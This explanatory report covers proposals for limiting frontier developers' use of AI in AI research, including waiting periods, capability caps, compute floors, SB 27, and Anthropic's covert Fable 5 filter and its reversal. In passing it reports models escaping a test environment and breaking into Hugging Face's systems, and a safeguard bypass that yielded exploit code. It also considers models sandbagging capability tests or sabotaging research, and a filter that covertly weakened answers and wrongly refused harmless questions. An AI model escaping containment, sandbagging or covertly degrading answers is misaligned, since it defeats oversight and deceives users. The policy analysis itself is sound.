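# Rules that stop only frontier AI developers from using AI to speed up AI research

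## How AI is used to build AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, are two of the few. For most of the field's history, people did all the work of designing and training such models, but the companies now give a growing share of it to their existing models. Several 2026 proposals would limit this practice only at frontier developers. Everyone else could still use the same AI to write software.

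Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do part or all of the work of designing, training and testing new AI models. Most of it uses agents, which are AI models connected to tools such as a file editor and a command line so that they can carry out tasks with many steps. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, agents also propose and test ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

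### From a research idea to a finished model

A frontier AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers. First the model predicts enormous amounts of text, and the training software adjusts the numbers after each error. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens the behaviour that led to success. A full-size run uses a lot of expensive hardware, so researchers try their ideas on a smaller scale first. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on the company's own use of AI, describes how researchers design an improvement, write tests to measure it, build the software to try it at scale, watch the training for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and merge the ideas that worked into a core training run. A problem at any step can delay the others.

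Humans still choose most of the ideas. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of task and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it in August 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a more direct test of this ability. Anthropic's staff collected 129 moments at which a company researcher had taken a detour, showed several Claude models the work up to that point, and had another Claude model judge whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model of April 2026, beat the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But the staff had picked those moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On 127 others, where the researcher's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

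AI agents can make substantial progress on a research problem once a person has set the direction. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which a group of agents worked on an open problem in safety research, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

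Every step of AI research after the initial idea needs software. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It distinguishes research scientists, who form hypotheses and decide which experiments deserve computing power, from research engineers, who write the code, keep experiments from crashing and look for ways to speed everything up. At the time, AI appeared to help most with engineering, especially coding. AI is now also used to check code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change before it enters the codebase.

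The measured gains look largest in running experiments. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about three times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speedups of real training. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee described the company's training of new experimental models as largely automated, with AI systems running the experiments that people direct.

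AI also makes and sorts the material that models learn from. Toner and colleagues describe the large-scale use of language models as judges that filter training data and grade solutions to problems, work that once required human judgement. One workshop participant from a frontier developer was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks), far more than he could have built himself.

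During large training runs, agents mostly monitor for problems and fix them. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging setting, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates the job would normally take two to three days. When a model is ready for testing, AI judges can also grade its answers, but at OpenAI people still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

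### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic says that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80% figure counts lines that went into production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Its leaders' higher public estimate, 90% or more, includes scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

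A count of code also doesn't show how much of that code was for making models more capable. Two other figures come closer to measuring this. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan et al., September 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that in August, AI systems were completing 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents working unaided completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

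Coding agents' estimated success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI's earlier report, from September, found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months.

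This evidence is open to question, partly because AI does much of the grading. A Claude model decides whether a Claude coding session succeeded, and OpenAI's September figures came from an AI classifier. The companies also have a financial interest in what they report. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) sets Anthropic's claims, and an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI assistance accounts for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, beside the company's plan to go public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. However, Toner and colleagues, whose workshop included people from government, academia and civil society, concluded from private conversations that the heavy use is real and more than marketing. That conclusion seems safe, but how much the use of AI speeds up research is far less certain.

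### The feedback loop

Better AI can do more AI research, which in turn produces better AI. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and predicted an "intelligence explosion". The AI Security Institute and Anthropic use the term "recursive self-improvement" only for the end state, in which an AI system builds its successor without any human involvement. Others use it for the loop at any stage, including the partial form that already exists. The broader sense is more useful for thinking about rules, because a rule aimed only at the end state would restrict nothing that companies do today.

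Partial automation speeds up AI research much less than full automation could, because the work that isn't automated still takes as long as before. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. The whole job then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the old time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if the automated part took no time, the job would go only five times faster. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. Anthropic already faces it, since its agents write code faster than its people can review it. Under full automation, no human work remains to slow the research, and the remaining limits are computing power, the time that experiments take and the difficulty of finding further improvements.

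Toner and colleagues sort the experts' expectations into four scenarios. In the first, AI takes over an ever larger fraction of the work, each gain leads to the next, and the boost over human-only research grows from 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond. The second starts the same way but stalls because each round of research yields too little to power the next. In the third, AI never masters some tasks, and these limit how much a company can speed up overall, as in Amdahl's law. In the fourth, progress may be very rapid but keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution, so people stay central. The early years may look alike in all four, which makes it hard to tell from observation which is correct. Someone who expects rapid progress can attribute each obstacle to missing tools, while a sceptic can regard each success as one more easy task.

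Chan and his co-authors lean towards the first picture. They point out that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more because a developer can run many copies of an AI system at once. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It also said it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic says full automation has not arrived and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

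### The same agent at a lab and at a bank

Using AI to build AI doesn't require a special tool. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied who uses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and compared individuals, outside organisations and OpenAI's own staff. A programmer at a bank may ask such an agent why the overnight payment jobs keep crashing, and an engineer at a frontier developer may ask it the same about training jobs. The two requests look almost the same, and so does the agent's work, which is to read the logs, change one setting and try again.

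The two uses differ first in purpose. The bank uses AI to get its payments through, while the frontier developer uses it to get a more capable model sooner, and that model can then help build the next one. But frontier developers also use AI for ordinary coding, much as the bank does. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors in the company's API, the connection through which other software reaches its models, by a factor of a thousand.

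Computing power is the second difference. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November. For every eight-hour day a person in OpenAI's research organisation worked in August, agents there worked 3.1 such days. The dollar figures cover only the agents. Testing whether an idea improves a model also requires training models with it, and OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. A bank programmer with the same agent and a good idea about training could not test it at scale.

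The third is access. Internal use, meaning a developer's own use of a model whether or not the public has it, often begins before release. In late July 2026, daily spending on AI per OpenAI researcher began to rise sharply, going from around $160 to about $600 within a month. The programmer Willison (2026) guessed on his weblog that staff had just received the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. This is only a guess, but it fits what Toner and colleagues heard at their workshop, where early internal use was common knowledge. Because internal use can begin before release, outsiders may be late to notice it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the full text of Chan's paper, points out that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside being able to see it.

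People fear that a fast loop would cause harm through its speed and the loss of human involvement. New abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, could arrive before anyone has measured them or built defences. Researchers who no longer do the work would understand less of the results, and faults in one generation of models could pass into the next and grow until people lose control. A company or state with a small lead might turn it into a decisive one. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for the industry to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

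The feedback loop that causes worry, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, runs inside a few companies, but the AI tools that drive it are sold to everyone. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement. Lawmakers have to answer that question and a harder one, which is whether a rule can stop frontier developers from using AI to speed up AI research, leave other users such as a bank's programmers alone, and still slow the loop.

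## Rules that would bind only frontier developers

As of early December 2026, every developer-only rule is either a proposal or a company's own promise. Under any of them, a bank's programmers could keep using the newest coding agents, while the company that built those agents would face limits on its own AI research. Some proposals would set a minimum age or a maximum capability for the models a developer uses in its own research. Others would limit the computing power that goes into research, or change which companies can use the best model.

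### Waiting periods

Under a waiting period, a developer that finishes training a model may not use it, for a set time, to make later models more capable. Research doesn't stop in the meantime. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that it carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.)

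Anthropic has adopted a waiting period for itself, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). After training each model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research to improve future models' capabilities, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Under that wording, Anthropic can still use the model for safety research or ordinary coding from the first day. Nobody outside the company can penalise it for breaking the promise, although the outside evaluators to whom it has given employee-like access might notice. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment that may grow longer. On the same day, Amodei announced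 a separate delay of at least six weeks to the start of training for one particular model.

Amodei wants Congress to slow the whole industry, and recommends a longer wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new frontier model to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control. The wait falls under one of his five principles for a federal law, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The others are compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing the frontier of AI. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer's systems, so they would be well placed to check whether researchers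 were observing the wait. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether, because he expects great benefits from AI and thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, had proposed a much longer wait in August. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as a best guess, that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. As worded, the restriction covers safety research as well as capabilities research. The authors would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but they would drop the exemptions if companies could exploit them too easily. Auditors would enforce the rule by looking at what a model was doing and deciding whether it counted as AI research. The authors think this is feasible "with some iteration".

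The most detailed version is in SB 27, a bill that State Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 7 December 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, set out its terms. They write for the AI Futures Project, support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. The bill would bind a "very large frontier developer", which has two defining features:

- It spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, counting computing power and staff pay.
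- It has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The waiting period applies to any model above that training size and starts from the developer's last change to the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Until the wait ends, the developer may train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers and run it for safety and security. It may not use the model internally to automate frontier AI research, or use anything the model generates to materially improve the design or training of frontier models. The bill doesn't yet give the length of the wait.

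The length of the wait matters a great deal. Suppose a developer finishes a better model every three months. With a 14-day wait, its researchers would use the previous model for two weeks and the newest one for the remaining eleven. With a 60-day wait, they would have the newest model for only the last month of each three-month cycle. A 90-day wait would keep them roughly one model behind, and a nine-month wait would keep them three models behind.

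The AI Futures Project sees benefits in a waiting period besides the delay. A new model might have goals its developers did not intend, and if it also did much of the research, it could sabotage that work or train the next model to share those goals. With a waiting period, a model capable of this would get the chance later. The public would also probably get each model before the developer's own researchers could build with it, the reverse of the usual order, which would give outsiders time to discover what it can do.

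The rule also has the largest effect when progress is fastest, because a nine-month-old model is then far behind the newest one. When progress is slow, the old model is nearly as good and the developer loses little. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that people who doubt rapid recursive self-improvement could accept the rule, since they would expect it to change little. This is a good argument for waiting periods over a fixed slowdown, but only if the wait is long compared with the time between models. A 14-day wait would rarely leave researchers more than one model behind unless progress became extraordinarily fast.

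### Capability caps

A capability cap bans AI research that uses models above a set level of ability. The AI Futures Project mentions one possible measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Researchers could use any model that scores below the limit, whatever its age, and the government could raise the limit over time.

A waiting period only delays the feedback loop, because researchers can eventually use every model to help build better ones. If a cap stays constant, they can never use models above it. The help they get from AI would then stop improving, except that they could run more copies of the permitted models or run them more cheaply. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could hold a cap constant on its own only if it set the cap fairly high. A low cap would presumably hurt American companies too much while developers abroad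 had no limit.

The strictest cap, zero, would ban all AI assistance in AI research. Staff at frontier developers would go back to writing code, running experiments and tracing crashes by hand. They could also lose the AI judges that filter training data and grade models' answers, so the ban would undo years of change in how the companies train models, as well as the recent spread of coding agents. The bank's programmers could still use their coding agents. The AI Futures Project calls a total ban the extreme end of the range and prefers the nine-month rule, which it considers more sustainable.

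Caps are harder to administer than waiting periods. An inspector can check a company's records to see when training ended, but a capability score depends on which tests the inspector uses and whether the model performs as well as it can. A developer might train a model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project proposes that auditors give the model extra training on AI research tasks to bring out its full ability, and that they review the company's research for signs that it trained the model to do badly.

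### Compute floors

A compute floor is a minimum share of a company's computing power that it must reserve for a specific purpose. The AI Futures Project suggests two floors as examples. A frontier developer would use at least 70% of its computing power to run models for outside customers, and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes or for donations of computing power to outside safety nonprofits. That would leave at most 5% for making its models more capable, including training runs, experiments and the AI agents that help with them.

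These floors don't restrict which models researchers use. A developer could use its newest agent for capabilities research the day after training it, but would have little computing power to run the agent or test its ideas. Compute floors also slow research that people do without AI, because their experiments need computing power too. A floor would therefore slow a company down even if AI turned out to contribute little to its research, whereas a waiting period or a capability cap would not.

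Serving customers could become a way of doing research. A friendly customer might use the company's model to produce training data and sell it back to the company. The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customer data or anything else they keep from serving customers. Auditors with as much access as a privileged employee would check how each company used its computing power. Staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough if the penalties were harsh enough. The government would also measure the capabilities of the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the floors if progress was too fast or too slow.

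A floor of 100% for outside customers amounts to a pause, since it leaves nothing for training new frontier models. The AI Futures Project suggests such a pause as a stopgap because it is simple enough to enforce with little preparation. During the pause, people could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and companies might generate training data to use when it ended.

The safety floor, which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger inspired, is harder to enforce because so much research improves both safety and capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. Companies know far more about their own work than a regulator does, so a regulator would struggle to judge whether they had labelled it honestly. The AI Futures Project proposes to avoid that judgement by making companies publish the code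 and results of all work done on the reserved computing power.

Suppose a company spends $100 million of this computing power on a project it calls safety research, and the project produces a better way to train models. Keeping the method secret would give the company an advantage over its rivals, but if it has to publish, it pays the $100 million and its rivals get the method for free. It therefore has little reason to disguise capabilities research as safety research. An auditor mainly has to check that the company published the work, which is far easier than deciding what the work was for.

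If companies had to publish everything, they might keep their best code and methods out of safety experiments, and the results would then apply less well to the models they actually use. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions for code that would reveal a model's design, and researchers could ask the auditors for others case by case. It would begin with a floor of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise it to about 25% once the arrangement worked. Even then, its projections assume that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of the company's computing power on them would.

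SB 27 would set a maximum share of computing power for frontier AI research instead of a minimum for other uses, though the percentage is still blank. Lifland and colleagues argue that this limit and the waiting period work well together, because the limit slows research immediately and the waiting period has the most effect once AI has taken over the research. In August the AI Futures Project had recommended choosing between compute floors and limits on the models used for research.

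The AI Futures Project's ideal rule would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company's work over a coming period, and the company would have to stay below a ceiling, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company could then move faster by making its work safer. But such estimates depend on judgement, and the group concedes that companies would pressure the assessors and that a hostile government could use the estimates against a company it disliked. Limits on shares of computing power are cruder but easier to check, and they apply equally to every company.

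### Barring the leader from its own best model

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, proposed a much simpler rule on Twitter in June 2026. The company with the top-ranked model must agree not to use that model for work on frontier AI, but everyone else may (Howard, 2026). Howard wrote that the frontier would then stop moving "by definition". He did not specify a waiting period or say who would enforce the rule. The restriction would presumably last as long as the company's model ranked first.

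The frontier could still advance under Howard's rule, so the claim about it is wrong. Suppose company A's best model scores 100 on some measure of ability and company B's scores 95. The rule stops A's researchers from using the 100-point model but lets B's researchers use it. B has its own chips, data and staff, and now has a better research tool than any it has built, so it may well train a model that scores 105, which would advance the frontier. B would then have to stop using its new model for frontier research, but A could use it and try for 110. The two companies could keep overtaking each other indefinitely without breaking the rule. A could also keep making progress on its own, whether B led or trailed, because it would still have its researchers and older models.

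The frontier would stop advancing only if no other company could use the leader's model to build a better one. This seems unlikely. Lotz quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", and a company that close could plausibly take the lead with a better research tool.

The rule would do more to prevent a concentration of power, which was Howard's other reason for it. A leader could no longer use each new model to extend its lead, and its rivals would get help in catching up. The rule's effect on the overall pace of progress is much less clear, because the leader would lose its best tool while every other company gained it. Howard himself doesn't want a slowdown. He would rather open recursive self-improvement to as many people as possible, and he offered the rule as a challenge to any company that has the best model and says the field should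 slow down. He had in mind Anthropic, which he accused of using its top model for frontier research while planning to sabotage others who tried to do the same.

A rule meant to hold back frontier AI development would have to cover every company able to advance the frontier, and both the models those companies build and the ones they get from each other. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule does this because it applies to any AI that a frontier developer uses for research, whoever built it. Anthropic's 14-day promise covers only the models that Anthropic trains.

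### Making developers share their internal models

Another proposal, called internal model transparency, would let frontier developers keep using their models internally. For as long as a developer used a model this way, it would have to offer the same model to researchers at rival developers. A regulator would check that rivals were getting the model the developer used itself.

The aim is to make the race to automate AI research less rewarding. At present, a company that builds an excellent research agent can keep it to itself for months and use it to improve the rest of its work. If rivals got the agent on the same day, the company would have paid for a tool that helped them all equally. A rival that had spent more on training data or chips could combine those with the shared agent and pull ahead. Each company would then have a reason to let the others pay for research agents, so they might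 all invest less in building such agents. Companies seem to value the advantage of keeping these tools from rivals. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models after OpenAI staff had used Claude Code in the run-up to the release of GPT-5.

Sharing could also reveal dangers earlier. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). One was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Safety teams at other companies might have spotted the problem if they had been able to test the prototype, but there is no way to know.

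Compulsory sharing is a risky way to slow AI down. It would probably speed up progress at first, because companies that had fallen behind would immediately get better tools. More companies would stay in the race, so a later agreement to slow down would need the consent of more companies. Progress would slow only if companies responded by investing less in research agents, but they have another strong reason to build these agents, because coding agents sell very well. A regulator would also have to decide which companies belong to the group, stop them from giving each other weakened models, and prevent them from charging so much that nobody could use the models. These tasks are smaller than inspecting all of a company's research, but the regulator would still need to know what each company is running internally.

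### The open letter and the bills

In late July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day, Nolan reports, including Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It doesn't ask any company to slow down now, and it doesn't propose a waiting period, a cap or a compute floor. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause but did want the option of slowing down later.

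The signatories want government help partly because a company that slows down alone may fall behind less cautious rivals. That could explain why Anthropic's own rule sets 14 days, far fewer than the 60 to 90 that its chief executive recommends for everyone. Critics can read the same difference as a sign of self-interest.

By early December, three serious bills on frontier AI were pending in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

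Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the speed of AI research. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of it on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft that followed would give powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. CAISI could require a developer to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on what goes into developing frontier models. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

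The draft would let CAISI decide how to limit what goes into developing a model. The limits could plausibly cover computing power, and perhaps the use of AI agents, but companies wouldn't know until CAISI acted. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because the feedback loop occurs there. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Hashim and his co-authors consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. Developers would also face civil penalties for violations, and liability for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

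Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence before it releases an advanced model. This wouldn't by itself stop the company from using an unreleased model in its research. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations to check the companies, while the SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing.

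None of these bills would override stronger state laws, so California could go further. The text of SB 27 includes both a waiting period and a limit on computing power for research, which would take effect on 1 April 2027. From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or set a minimum share of computing power for safety. Lifland and colleagues report that only the state's Attorney General could enforce the bill, through court orders and fines. The maximum fine for each violation would be $1 million a day or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, but the percentage is also blank. Developers would have to publish reports on their models' capabilities, their use of computing power and how much their staff think AI speeds up their work. Independent checks of those reports would not begin until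 October 2028, 18 months after the limits took effect.

California's Department of Justice and its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, are co-sponsors of SB 27, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill by an AI policy writer. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but says he would not have a year earlier, when he would have worried more about clumsy or excessive enforcement. He changed his mind because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. He also mentions SB 11, a separate California bill that would impose an outright moratorium. Legislators have yet to fill in the blanks in SB 27, so its waiting period could be as short as Anthropic's fortnight or as long as the nine months that the AI Futures Project proposed.

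## Restrictions on everyone's use of AI for coding and AI research

A general restriction limits the use of AI for coding or AI research by all users, or by all users of a given model. Unlike SB 27 or Anthropic's 14-day promise, it can affect the bank's programmers, university researchers and small start-ups as well as frontier developers. It may block one kind of request from all users, control who can use a model, or ban everyone from doing certain AI research. In June 2026 Anthropic blocked one kind of request in a new model, and three days later the US government restricted access to that model. A ban on certain AI research exists so far only as a draft treaty.

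### Anthropic's filter on frontier model development

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners that defend important software. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations for risky subjects such as hacking and biological weapons. When a classifier flagged a conversation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

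Anthropic treated requests about building frontier models differently. On page 13 of Fable 5's 319-page system card, the document in which it reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic originally wrote that it would "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development" (an LLM is a large language model). Anthropic soon replaced this wording, which Willison (2026) reproduced. Its examples were the software for the first stage of training, the systems that spread a training run over many computers, and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less well and without notifying the user.

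Anthropic said it could weaken the answers by altering the user's request before the model received it, or by retraining a small set of the model's weights. It could also use steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it works. The company expected these measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than one organisation in a thousand.

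Anthropic's stated worry was that Claude would speed up other developers, whose models might be just as dangerous but have weaker safeguards. In its revised *System Card* (2026), the company adds that it is uncertain how severe this risk is. Anthropic also had a commercial rule to enforce. Its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, and it had invoked them in August 2025 when it cut off OpenAI's access. A company can cut off only the customers it has caught, but a filter checks each request as it arrives, so it can also stop customers who hide what they are building.

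Researchers objected within hours of the release. Goldman (2026) collected the reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, called the hidden limits "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that they strengthened the case that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected to concentrating these abilities in one company, which he thought would slow science. Others objected only to the secrecy. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had legitimate reasons, including commercial ones, to stop others from building frontier models with Fable, but had made a serious mistake in hiding the restriction.

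Anthropic stopped hiding the filter on the evening of 10 June. Users would now see when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8, and customers who connect their own software to the model would get a reason for each refusal. The company said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. In a statement that Willison also reproduced, it said it had hidden the filter because users can probe a visible one until they find a wording that gets through. A visible filter therefore has to be robust, which takes time to build. A hidden filter can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with few false alarms.

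The visible filter therefore probably catches more harmless requests than the 0.03% estimate suggests, since that figure described the hidden version. A reader of Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* reported that a question about an obscure 2012 paper on reinforcement learning had set off a classifier. Fable 5's other filters were similarly oversensitive at first. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade.

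Academics are especially likely to set off such a filter because it classifies requests by their text, and academics' requests look like a frontier developer's. Suppose a doctoral student asks Fable 5 to repair code that splits a training run across 16 chips. An engineer whose run uses 16,000 chips may ask for nearly the same repair. The engineer could build a frontier model and the student couldn't, mainly because the engineer has far more computing power, which the classifier can't detect. Much safety research involves training models, so it resembles frontier development too.

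The hidden version would have harmed academics further. If an experiment went badly, the student wouldn't have known whether the idea was wrong or the restriction had made Fable 5 perform worse. Anyone measuring the model's abilities would have had the same problem. With a visible filter, the student at least knows to use another model. Lambert suggests giving academics and nonprofit researchers unrestricted access once Anthropic has checked who they are.

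The filter apparently never applied to Anthropic's own researchers. The company built it into Fable 5, while its staff used Mythos 5, and said the aim was to avoid helping other developers. Howard's rule would have restricted Anthropic's researchers instead of outsiders. Rivals such as OpenAI also lost little, because they have strong models of their own. The restriction was hardest on people who had no frontier model, who are the least able to advance the frontier.

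### The export controls of June 2026

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its weaker models stayed available, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

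The government was concerned about hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

Although the order had nothing to do with AI research, it shows that a limit on access stops harmless requests along with the harmful ones, which a filter tries to separate. A bank's programmer who had started using Fable 5 to fix the overnight payment jobs lost access for more than two weeks because of what someone else might do with the model.

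The legal basis for such an order is also uncertain. The Commerce Department regularly sends companies private letters that require licences for particular exports, such as chips for China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this order's breadth unprecedented. Mayer Brown points out that the department published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

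On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

For the last few days of the controls, then, all of Anthropic's staff could use Mythos 5 while the public had neither model. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay on the AI Futures Project's notes blog, argues that such gaps are dangerous. Because developers use a model internally first, one that has unintended goals or serves only a few people may already have shaped its successor by the time developers test its safety before public release.

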